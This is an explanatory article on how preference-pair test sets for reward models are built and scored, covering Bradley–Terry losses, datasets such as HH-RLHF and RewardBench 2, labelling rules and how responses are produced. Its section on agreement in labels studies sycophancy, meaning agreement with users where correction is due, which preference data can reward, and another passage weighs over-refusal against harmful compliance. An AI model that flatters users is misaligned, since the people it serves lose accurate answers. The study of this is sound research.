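# Building preference-pair test sets for reward models

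## What preference pairs are and what a test set of them measures

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that marks one response as better ("chosen") and the other as worse ("rejected"). Developers of language models collect large numbers of these pairs to train reward models, sometimes called preference models. A reward model gives each response a score, which is meant to predict which response people would prefer or which better meets a stated standard. Developers also keep some pairs out of training to test whether the reward model scores the chosen response above the rejected one.

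Comparisons are useful because many tasks have no answer key. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater who doesn't know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 may still pick the better of two with confidence. Lambert adds in *Preference Data*, an online textbook chapter, that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-N selection, a language model produces N responses to the same prompt, and the system keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. This does not change the language model.

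In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model on people's comparisons of responses, then adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model limits how much this training can exploit errors in the scores.

### From a judgment to a label

In *Lecture 8*, Lambert illustrates a comparison with two responses to a user who asks for the capital of France. Response A is just "Paris". Response B adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. The annotator in the example prefers B.

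A judgment is one annotator's verdict on one pair. Annotators often record how strongly they prefer one response, but most of that detail is lost when judgments are turned into labels. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let annotators express a strength of preference, discarded the comparisons with the weakest preference, and weighted the rest equally. A moderate preference for B and an overwhelming one therefore produce the same training example. When several people judge a pair, a majority vote also loses detail, because the label is B whether the vote was three to none or two to one.

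The label also depends on the annotator's instructions and on the other response in the pair. Both answers about Paris are correct, and an annotator told to reward brevity could reasonably choose A. Lambert notes that the chosen response is often only the better of the two, and both may be wrong. A label also doesn't show that anyone checked the facts. Bai and colleagues told their annotators that lying isn't helpful, but found that the annotators often preferred responses with broken web links.

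### From a label to a score

To train on labels, developers need a rule that connects them to scores. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between two scores. With r(A) and r(B) for the scores of the two Paris answers, the formula is:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(B) − r(A))))

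The training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded label:

loss = −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected)

Say the reward model gives B a score of 1.2 and A a score of 0.4. The difference, called the margin, is 0.8, so the probability of preferring B is 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 0.69. The annotator also chose B, so the loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. If the annotator had chosen A, the model would have given that label a probability of 0.31, and the loss would have been 1.17.

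Training adjusts the parameters to widen the margin in favour of the chosen response. The size of the adjustment is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the opposite label, which is 0.31 when the label is B and 0.69 when it is A. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin barely change the parameters.

Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would have produced the same probability and loss. Zhao proves that adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged. A score of 1.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and comparing it with a score from another prompt is unreliable. This is one reason researchers test reward models on pairs instead of reading their scores directly.

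### From a score to a test result

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), an early and widely used benchmark for reward models, has the model score each response in a pair separately and counts a win if the chosen response scores higher. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that end in a win.

The Paris pair, with scores of 1.2 and 0.4, counts as a win, and it would count equally if the scores were 0.41 and 0.40. Pairwise accuracy does not depend on the size of the margin, so it cannot distinguish a model that separates the responses clearly from one that barely separates them.

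A model that assigns scores at random ranks about half the pairs correctly, so the baseline for any result is 50%. *RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark built around subtle errors and differences of style, reports 69.5% for Nemotron-340B-Reward, a very large reward model of the time. That is about two-fifths of the way from guessing to a perfect result. Another leading model, Skywork-Reward, fell to 46.6% on pairs where the worse response had the more appealing style. On a large enough test, a result below 50% means that the scores systematically follow something other than the quality the labels are based on.

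Some test sets use a best-of-N format, in which one of N responses is correct. Random guessing is then correct 1/N of the time, or 25% for the four-response items that make up most of RewardBench 2.

In every format, the result measures how well the reward model agrees with the labels on a particular collection of responses. It does not directly measure how good a language model will become after training against the reward model's scores. For this reason, Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy".

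### Scores, verdicts and implicit rewards

A reward model is usually a language model with its word-predicting output replaced by a single number. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to compare or rate responses. In the pairwise version that *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes, the judge receives the prompt and both responses and must predict which one a human user would prefer. If it returns only a verdict, the tester counts how often that verdict matches the label. Some reward models now resemble judges. *RightDiff* (2026), for example, trains a "generative" reward model, which writes out a comparison before giving a verdict.

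Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It trains a language model on the preference pairs themselves, raising the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, and measures the change against a fixed reference model, usually the model before this training. A tester can recover an implicit reward from the result:

implicit reward = β × ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the reference model) + a term that depends only on the prompt

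The constant β sets how strongly the method ties the trained model to the reference. The last term is the same for both responses, so it cancels. If β is 0.2, and training has raised the log-probability of answer B by 5 and of answer A by 1, the margin is 0.2 × (5 − 1) = 0.8. This is the same margin as before, so the preference probability is again 0.69. The calculation requires access to both models, so Lambert and colleagues could test DPO models only where the reference model was available.

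How well DPO models do depends heavily on the test, so one test's results can't support a general conclusion about the method. In RewardBench, the largest Tülu 2 DPO model reached 97.5% on ordinary chat pairs but only 52.8% on older human preference sets, where the best conventional reward models scored around 75%. Some conventional models had trained on data from those older sets, but that can't fully explain the gap, since Starling-RM-34B had not and still scored 71.4%. *RM-Bench*, however, found DPO models ahead of comparable conventional ones.

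### Why a good training pair can be a bad test pair

Suppose 100 annotators judge the Paris pair and 69 choose B. If all 100 verdicts go into training as separate examples, the 31 dissenting ones do little harm, because the average loss is lowest when the model gives B a probability of 0.69, which corresponds to a margin of 0.8. The model learns to rank B higher, as the majority did, by a margin that reflects the size of that majority.

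Real training sets rarely hold 100 verdicts on one pair, but they do hold many similar pairs, and random errors across them tend to cancel. Bai and colleagues relied on this when they mostly let annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would serve as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Their own researchers agreed with the annotators only about 63% of the time, yet the largest reward model trained on the annotators' labels matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the annotators did. The comparison covered only about 320 examples, but the result is what one would expect if much of the noise had averaged out.

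Testing does not have this advantage, because each test label is treated as correct. If one of the 100 annotators, chosen at random, labels the Paris pair, there is a 31% chance that the label will be A. In that case, a model that ranks B higher is marked wrong even though it agrees with the majority. On a test made up entirely of pairs like this, a model that always agreed with the majority would score about 69%. Adding more such pairs would make that estimate more precise but would not raise the expected score.

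Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench partly because, they write, disagreement between annotators limits accuracy on older test sets to between 60% and 70%. That range looks too low to be a strict limit, since the best models in their own results average about 75% on such sets. Part of the gap may arise because agreement between annotators can understate the accuracy a model could achieve. If two annotators each side with the majority 69% of the time, independently of one another, they agree with each other only 57% of the time (0.69² + 0.31²). Whatever the exact limit, a result of 68% might come from a mediocre model or from one close to the highest accuracy the labels allow.

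RewardBench looked for pairs with a checkable reason for the label, such as a bug in the code or a wrong fact. By that standard, the Paris pair is a weak test item. Changing the rejected answer to "Lyon" would make it a sound one, but the pair would then teach a reward model little about how much detail people like.

Averaging also has a limit in training, because it removes only errors that point in different directions. If annotators habitually favour long answers, a model trained on more of their labels learns the habit more reliably. The habit will then raise the model's score on a test set labelled by the same people.

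### How public preference data developed

The first widely used public datasets, such as OpenAI's comparisons of summaries and the Stanford Human Preferences data from online forums, each covered one kind of material. HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless"), which the AI company Anthropic released in April 2022, was broader. Bai and colleagues hired crowdworkers, most of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, to hold open-ended conversations with 52-billion-parameter language models. At each turn the worker saw two replies and, for the helpfulness data, chose the more helpful and honest one. For the harmlessness data, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply.

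The collection had three parts:

- a base set, with 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons;
- a set whose replies came from best-of-N selection, usually with N = 16, with 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons;
- an "online" set of 22,000 helpfulness comparisons, using RLHF models that the researchers updated roughly every week.

That makes about 162,000 comparisons. When the researchers vetted their most prolific workers, roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data.

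Later users have used different subsets of HH-RLHF. RewardBench takes 6,192 test pairs from the helpfulness portion, while *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) removes long samples and keeps 1,878. Two accuracies reported on HH-RLHF may therefore come from quite different tests.

Human judgments were slow and expensive to collect, so the next datasets often used a model's ratings instead. For each of 63,967 prompts, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, collected responses from four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 rate the responses for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, which yielded 340,025 pairs. A reward model trained on this data alone predicted the human choice in 66.7% of Anthropic's helpfulness test pairs, so the labels clearly contained information about human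 preferences, but they also reflected GPT-4's faults. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, note that GPT-4 scored only 86.0% on RewardBench as a judge and tends to favour its own responses. UltraFeedback also came without a test set.

Other groups went back to human annotators and collected several judgments per pair. NVIDIA collected three to five independent judgments per sample for HelpSteer2-Preference in 2024, and again for its larger successor, HelpSteer3-Preference. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref as having four judgments on each of 10,461 pairs, two from ordinary crowdworkers and two from experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field. MultiPref has about 3% as many pairs as UltraFeedback, but users can see where annotators disagreed.

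By 2026, preference pairs were plentiful. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) released about 500,000, which language models had written from survey answers given by people in 20 countries. The labels are inferences from those answers; nobody in those countries had compared the responses. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* released 6,390 comparisons of AI-built websites, each with the vote of a real user who had spent at least a minute trying the sites. *RightDiff*, from November 2026, still drew its training data from four existing public sources, including a Skywork collection of 80,000 pairs.

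Repeated human judgments remained much scarcer. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) released 233,319 comparisons by annotators in five countries, but at least ten people had judged the same responses for only 2,582 prompts. The companies that pay for the most annotation publish little of it. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no openly available model had come with its complete human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

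## Deciding what counts as the better response

The right label for the Paris pair depends on whether the criteria favour brevity or detail. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset of more than 20,000 examples built around reversals of this kind. Each example combines a prompt and two responses with a stated criterion, and each has a twin with a different criterion and the opposite label. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One criterion favours the essay that includes verified nutritional facts and history, and the other favours the essay that considers the effect of pineapple pizza on the food industry. A reward model that sees only the prompt and the two essays must pick the same essay both times, so it gets one twin right and the other wrong and scores 50%.

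In most test sets, the builders decide beforehand what makes a response better instead of attaching a criterion to each pair. They can base the labels on a checkable fact, a written rule or the annotators' preferences.

### Facts, rules and tastes

Labels are most reliable when anyone can check them, for example by running code against its tests. Test sets with such labels can also separate models well. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025), seven reward models scored between 59.0% and 84.1% on *RewardBench 2* (2025), which gives correctness a lot of weight, but only between 60.0% and 68.7% on a set of subjective everyday tasks. Disagreement between annotators probably explains part of the narrower range.

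But checking facts misses much of what people care about, since two correct answers pass the same check. On Math Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, the person who asks a question can mark one answer as accepted. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to predict which answers people accepted. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen accepted answer scores higher than a randomly chosen one that wasn't accepted. Guessing gives 0.5. Programs that checked correctness reached at most 0.55, while written criteria such as "every inference warranted, no jumps" reached about 0.65.

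A written rule can cover qualities that no program can check, and outsiders can read and dispute it. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), annotators from the legal field wrote rubrics that list what a sound answer must contain. A language model scored open-ended responses against the rubrics, and the builders kept a pair only if a human reviewer confirmed the resulting label.

Dividing a rule into parts can make it easier to apply. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.00% and 66.53%) than when they gave one overall verdict (61.65%). However, the parts may conflict. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a test set for judges of responses to images and text, has a separate human label for each criterion, and for 315 of its 425 prompts the preferred response differs between at least two criteria. A builder must either report such labels separately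 or decide how to combine them. In *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), Ji, Hong and colleagues collected both separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness and single labels for which annotators weighed the two together.

The exact wording of a labeling rule also affects what a test set measures. The harmlessness labels in PKU-SafeRLHF mark the safer of two responses, even if both are unsafe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) checked 43,452 of the pairs with GPT-4o-mini, which classified 82.2% of the chosen responses as unsafe. Many of those labels may be correct by their own criterion, but a high score on them doesn't show that a reward model can tell safe responses from unsafe ones. Keeping only the pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one left 6,962, or 16%.

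"Unsafe" also needs a definition. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports that relabelling PKU-SafeRLHF responses under a stricter rubric mainly changed the labels of neutrally worded factual material that could still help someone cause harm. These labels changed because the two rules differed, not because of random errors.

Even a clear rule doesn't guarantee that a pair tests it, because the chosen response may also be more fluent or better formatted. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) addresses this by favouring pairs in which the chosen response's lead on the criterion is larger than its lead in overall quality. It also requires the chosen response to be ahead on both, which removes every pair in which the response that better meets the criterion is worse overall, although those pairs best reveal whether a model follows the criterion. *Omni-Reward* (2025) tested whether LLM judges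 follow a written criterion by first recording which response each judge preferred without one. On pairs where the criterion went against that preference, average accuracy was 26.32% lower for GPT-4o-mini and 18.50% lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A builder can give annotators little instruction and record which response they prefer, as Bai and colleagues largely did for HH-RLHF. This captures preferences that nobody thought to write down, but users of the data have to work out what the labels measure.

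### An ordered rule, step by step

One way to combine several criteria is to rank them and choose the response that does better on the highest-ranked criterion where the two differ. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) used such a rule for a separate dataset, also called LegalRewardBench, which tests whether reward models favour answers based on the documents supplied with a question.

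The researchers started with 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with a reference answer and a passage that supports it. For every question they assembled six sets of ten passages. Three sets included the supporting passage among nine distractors, and three left it out, along with everything from the same part of the source. Four language models answered from each set, which produced 2,400 responses. An LLM judge labelled each response, and the researchers compared the responses in pairs.

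If the supporting passage was present, they applied four tests in order:

1. Answer behaviour: an attempt to answer beats an abstention, meaning a statement that the passages are insufficient.
2. Faithfulness: an answer that the passages fully support beats one that they don't.
3. Correctness: an answer that agrees with the reference beats one that doesn't.
4. Completeness: an answer with the essential conditions and exceptions beats one without them.

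The researchers compared the two responses in each pair on four tests, in order, and chose the one that did better on the first test where they differed. They discarded pairs that tied on all four tests. If the supporting passage was missing, they considered only whether each response answered or abstained, and labelled the abstention as better.

For example, one question is whether a judge must excuse a potential juror who knows the accused. The passage says that the court "may" excuse someone who can't be impartial. One model answered no, because the passage permits excusing the juror but doesn't require it. Another replied that there wasn't enough context to answer. The first response wins at step 1, so the later steps aren't used.

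Four responses make six pairs, so the 600 combinations of question and passages gave 3,600 comparisons, of which 1,220 survived. To see where they came from, suppose that the supporting passage is present and that two models answer while two abstain. Four of the six pairs set an answer against an abstention, so step 1 decides them. The two abstentions tie. Only one pair, the two answers, gets as far as faithfulness. The final counts have the same tilt:

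| What decided the label | All pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Answer behaviour, supporting passage present | 610 | 91 |
| Answer behaviour, supporting passage missing | 347 | 47 |
| Faithfulness | 169 | 12 |
| Correctness | 56 | 4 |
| Completeness | 38 | 2 |
| Total | 1,220 | 156 |

In 138 of the 156 test pairs, the better response is the one that correctly answers or abstains. A reward model that got all of these right and guessed on the rest would be expected to get 147 pairs right, or 94%. Only four pairs test legal correctness, so each one changes the correctness score by 25 percentage points. A high overall score is therefore good evidence that a model can identify when to abstain, but almost no evidence that it can identify correct statements of law.

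The order also has consequences that a lawyer might reject. When the supporting passage is present, an attempted answer beats an abstention even if the answer is wrong, although Franzone and colleagues write that refusing is often better than confident legal reasoning without support. The damage is probably limited, because the judge rated 86% of attempted answers as fully supported. A faithful but incorrect answer also beats a correct one that includes an unsupported claim. Swapping steps 2 and 3 would reverse that label. The researchers acknowledge that other orderings are possible.

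A rule this explicit is at least easy to reapply. When the researchers repeated the labelling with three other LLM judges, 91.7% of the pairs kept the same preferred response and 1.2% reversed. This shows consistency between judges, but no legal expert checked the labels.

### What annotators' choices contain

When annotators follow their own taste, researchers have to infer the criteria from the annotators' choices. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) developed a three-step method for this and applied it to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers.

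First, they convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that reconstructs this difference from a few features. Theirs has 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. This step doesn't use the preference labels.

Second, a language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the responses differ, for example "uses emojis". Another model judges 300 other pairs by that description. The researchers keep the feature only if these judgments correlate significantly with the feature's recorded strength.

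Third, they estimate how each feature relates to the labels:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + β × feature difference + γ × length difference)

Here σ is the same S-shaped function that turns a margin into a probability in the Bradley–Terry model, and α is a constant. The coefficient β measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice between responses of similar length. The researchers also convert β into a change in win rate, the share of comparisons that a response wins.

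The first two steps identify the ways the paired responses differ, which Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences. If both responses in every pair reflect secular values, labelling cannot show whether annotators prefer secular or traditional values. The third step identifies expressed preferences, the differences that predict which response people chose.

PRISM and Community Alignment, the five-country dataset from Zhang, Milli and colleagues, both told annotators to start a conversation about values, but they measured different preferences because their responses varied in different ways. PRISM drew its responses from 21 models, with settings that made the output more random, and these responses differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question at all. Community Alignment prompted one model for four responses with "diverse values", and these differ more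 in substance, such as whether they bring up the environment or social justice. A builder can check how the responses differ before paying for any labels.

On average, the features predicted people's choices with an AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. They achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over chance on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between two models' answers, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. A short list of features evidently can't capture everything HH-RLHF annotators wanted.

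A feature can predict annotators' choices without being the reason for them. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowers a response's win rate by 34 percentage points, although 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. In the examples, people who asked for formal outfits or help with a first website got environmental advice they hadn't requested. The annotators were probably rejecting the advice because it was irrelevant, but a reward model could learn to penalise the topic itself.

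Datasets also conflict. In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowers a response's win rate by 31 points, more than any other feature. In HH-RLHF, engaging with a violent or illegal request lowers the win rate by 14 points. Flippant jokes help on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt in HH-RLHF. No reward model can do well on two test sets that reward opposite behaviour. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn superficial cues such as text format.

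Movva and colleagues then tested the effect of changing the labels. A small reward model trained on Chatbot Arena scored 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%, because it had learned the voters' dislike of refusals and the test favored refusals. The researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature. The retrained model scored 46.2% on safety, with no significant loss on the other parts of the benchmark.

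The same swaps also changed the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which ranks language models by Elo, a rating calculated from wins and losses. With the 1,000 labels reversed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the ratings of 16 of the 30 models changed by at least 50 points.

These swaps replaced one criterion with another that is also open to argument. One of the pairs with the strongest refusal feature has a prompt requesting a comic interview with a plane-crash survivor who hints that she ate the other passengers. After the swap, the refusal counts as the better response, though plenty of people who want safe models would disagree.

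### How agreement gets into the labels

Loose criteria may also reward sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines this as agreeing with a user when the situation calls for correction or qualification. This definition excludes agreeing with a true statement, which is a good answer.

They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets. A language model judged whether the user's claims were valid and placed each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In a check on 299 examples, it matched the majority of three human raters 92% of the time. The researchers then took the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less so. The table gives the results in percentage points:

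| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall gaps are modest and some of the agreement is deserved, so the results only weakly support the common view that human feedback simply teaches models to flatter people. The last row is more worrying, because Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response most strongly when the user's moral claim was invalid.

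Community Alignment looks better partly because its responses were equally agreeable in 69.8% of comparisons. Without those ties, the more agreeable response still won less often in Community Alignment (about 52% of the time) than in the other two datasets (about 59%). Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the annotators' role contributes to this difference, since Chatbot Arena voters pick what they like, while Community Alignment annotators may think more consciously about values. That is plausible, but the prompts and responses also differ between the datasets, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

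Writing criteria down doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The same researchers had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for 20 appealing values, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small language model on each rubric, and separately on one favouring the opposite value. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.88% with the original rubrics and 36.93% with the opposite ones. The researchers had picked these values because they expected such an effect, and 20 randomly chosen values gave mixed results. The experiment therefore shows that a kind-sounding rubric can reward sycophancy, but not how often this happens.

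### What written criteria miss

A rubric may also be sound but omit much of what people value. To estimate how much, Spangher and colleagues collected 2.8 million texts with real outcomes, such as merged code, accepted papers, book deals and upvotes, covering 42 prediction tasks in seven fields. For each task they compared three predictors: a set of programs, a larger set that added written criteria applied by a language model, and a model trained directly on the texts and outcomes. They call preferences verifiable if programs can check them and articulable if people can put them into words. Anything that only the trained model captures may be a tacit preference, which people share but can't easily state.

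Upvotes on Reddit stories illustrate the calculation. Programs and written criteria together reached an AUC of 0.665, and the trained model reached 0.792. Since guessing gives 0.5, the share of predictable preference that the criteria captured was:

(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) ≈ 57%

Increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665 but didn't close the gap. The researchers estimated that adding more criteria would not raise the AUC above 0.668.

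The criteria captured at least 85% of predictable preference in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. The result also depended on who was judging. For stories that experts had picked for best-of lists, the researchers found no gap. A builder testing a model's taste in fiction therefore loses less by writing a rubric if the aim is to match editors rather than a crowd of readers.

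The missing part affects which texts rank highest. When the criteria and the trained model differed on which paper in a group would be highly cited, the trained model was right 4.4 times as often. A reward model could therefore score very well on a test built from a rubric and still choose poorly by the standards of the people the rubric is meant to represent.

Spangher and colleagues do not claim that the whole gap is tacit knowledge. Citations and upvotes also depend on timing, topic and visibility, and they could correct only for the influences they found. They tested several other explanations, including weak judges and too few criteria, and none accounted for the gap.

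### One pair, two labels

In another pair from the legal dataset, the question is what sentence the accused received, and the passages don't contain the answer. Response A states that the context is insufficient, while Response B states that the accused received five years in prison.

Under the ordered rule, A is the chosen response. Another builder might show annotators the question and both responses, without the passages, and ask which response is more helpful. Many would probably pick B. In HH-RLHF, Movva and colleagues found that expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered a response's win rate by 14 points. A reward model that gives A a score of 0.3 and B a score of 1.5 is wrong under the ordered rule, but right if the annotators' preference for B sets the label.

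The choice of which response to label as better can greatly change a model's score across a whole test. Franzone and colleagues ran several models on ContextualJudgeBench, a general test of answers based on supplied documents, where abstaining also counts as correct when the evidence is missing. On the pairs with missing evidence, Skywork-Reward-8B scored 2.0%, but would have scored 98.0% if the labels were reversed.

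If such pairs make up a share f of a test, and a model gets a share a of them right, reversing their labels changes its overall accuracy by:

change = f × (1 − 2a)

If these pairs made up a tenth of the test, Skywork-Reward-8B would gain 0.1 × (1 − 0.04), or 9.6 percentage points. A version of Ministral-8B that Franzone and colleagues trained to follow the evidence scored 78.0% on the same pairs, so it would lose 5.6 points. If both models had started at 75% overall, Skywork-Reward-8B would score 84.6% and the Ministral-8B version 69.4%.

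## Choosing prompts and producing the responses to compare

Once the criteria are settled, a builder needs prompts and at least two responses to each. One response has to be better by the stated criteria, and nothing else should reveal which one it is. If one writer supplied all the correct answers and another supplied all the wrong ones, a reward model could get a perfect score by telling the writers apart.

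### Where prompts come from

Logged chats are the most realistic source of prompts, but they have no answer keys and vary widely in quality. About 70% of the prompts in *RewardBench 2* are previously unseen questions from real users, gathered through WildChat, a project that records people's conversations with ChatGPT with their consent. The builders used classifiers to rate the prompts and sort them by topic, inspected them by hand, and ended up with about 3,000 candidates across all sources. Further checks left 1,865.

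Older benchmarks supply prompts with answer keys or test programs, so a builder can check thousands of responses with little effort. However, benchmark questions are tidier than users' requests, and reward models may have been trained on them. Many are also too easy or too hard to use. *RM-Bench* sampled several GPT-4o solutions to each of 984 coding prompts from an older benchmark and kept only the 228 prompts that yielded both a correct and an incorrect solution. GPT-4o is unreliable on these prompts, so the test's difficulty depends partly on the model that wrote the answers.

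Rewriting old prompts makes memorised answers less useful, but the original answer keys may no longer apply. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned prompts from six older benchmarks into more varied and complex ones, and relied on an LLM judge instead of answer keys.

Writing prompts for the test gives builders the most control. "Name a color of the rainbow", from *RewardBench 2*, has seven correct answers, so they can list them all. But few people ask a chatbot such questions, and someone who writes every prompt tests only the difficulties they thought of.

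### Ways to get a worse response

The easiest method is to pair a strong model's answer with a weaker model's. For some chat items in the first RewardBench, Lambert and colleagues paired GPT-4 Turbo with Alpaca 7B, a far less capable model, and checked the labels by hand. The chat section proved easy, and the best reward model got 99.4% of it right. Strong models also have recognisable styles, which a reward model can learn to reward instead of quality.

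*DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) shows the damage this can do in training data. Huang and Goyal paired answers from Gemma-2-9B with answers from the weaker Mistral-7B and always labelled Gemma's as better. A reward model that judged each pair preferred Gemma's answer only about 70% of the time. Huang and Goyal then trained three language models on each set of labels and tested them on four measures. Training the two Llama models on the fixed labels worsened six of their eight results, while training them on the reward model's labels improved all eight. Gemma's answers differed consistently in style, for example by using more emojis, and the trained models learned these differences.

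Another method is to ask a model a slightly altered version of the prompt and use its answer as the worse response to the original. The answer is fluent and well formatted, so a reward model can't easily reject it on style. But the reward model can reject it by checking only whether it matches the question, without checking whether anything in it is true.

Builders can also produce rejected responses by instructing a model to make mistakes. *RewardBench 2* compared answers containing natural factual errors with answers from models instructed to insert subtle ones. The natural errors were harder for reward models to detect. Inserted errors can be implausible. For example, one rejected answer in the benchmark, to a question about types of cricket, mentions a "bat-smacking bonus".

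Making a small edit to a good answer can produce a wrong answer that is otherwise nearly the same. In an example from *RM-Bench*, the correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, but it scored a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66. However, the new error may clash with the text around it, which provides a clue that the answer is wrong. In this example, the rest of the sentence still describes superposition, with a cat that is both alive and dead.

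Natural errors avoid most of these problems. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues for using "unforced" errors, which models make when they are trying to answer correctly, because a reward model will face these errors in use. To find them, a builder samples many answers and checks each one, which is easy only when a program or answer key can verify the answers.

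Even when the errors are natural, answer length can help identify the wrong answer. In the coding pairs that Frick and colleagues built this way, a baseline that ranks answers by length alone was right 31% of the time, so the opposite rule would have been right about 69% of the time. Only one of the 15 reward models and judge set-ups they tested beat that. On their other four subjects, the length baseline scored between 48% and 52%, so length was almost no help.

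### A telltale answer format

The maths items in the first RewardBench show how much a formatting difference can distort a result. For each of 447 problems, Lambert and colleagues paired a reference solution with a wrong one from a language model. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) noticed that every correct solution had its final answer in a box, while every wrong solution had it under the heading "# Answer". When they swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%. That is still well above chance, so the reward models had not relied on the format alone.

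The correct solutions were also the work of people, who write shorter and less detailed solutions than language models do. RewardMATH, a later benchmark, uses problems from the same source but has GPT-4 rewrite the correct solution and sets it against nine wrong ones from models. *AceMath* reports results on both:

| Reward model | RewardBench maths | RewardMATH |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 10.0% |
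| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 96.0% | 68.5% |

Only part of the drop comes from having to pick one answer from ten instead of one from two. A model that beat each wrong answer 96.9% of the time, independently, would beat all nine about 75% of the time (0.969⁹), but the Skywork model did so 22.2% of the time. *AceMath* (2024) also shows that the older test missed a large difference between the two models, which scored within a point of each other on it.

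### The six domains of RewardBench 2

Apart from the questions with several correct answers, each item in *RewardBench 2* has one correct response and three wrong ones. The builders chose a different way of producing and checking the responses for each domain:

| Domain | Items | Source of the wrong responses | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Natural errors and models told to err | Two LLM judges must agree |
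| Precise instructions | 160 | Natural failures to follow an instruction | A program, then a person |
| Maths | 183 | Natural errors | Majority vote, then a person |
| Safety | 450 | Models that comply when they should refuse | GPT-4o with rubrics, then a person |
| Focus | 495 | Answers to altered prompts | People checked the method, not every item |
| Ties | 102 | Written by hand with help from AI | A person |

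For factuality, GPT-4o labelled each response accurate or inaccurate, and the builders used these labels to assemble items of four responses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then compared the four responses in each item and picked the most accurate. The builders dropped the roughly 30% of items on which the two judges disagreed. Agreement between judges makes a label more credible, but both may share the same false belief. Using only natural errors would have made the test harder, but there were too few, so a little over half of the material came from models told to make errors.

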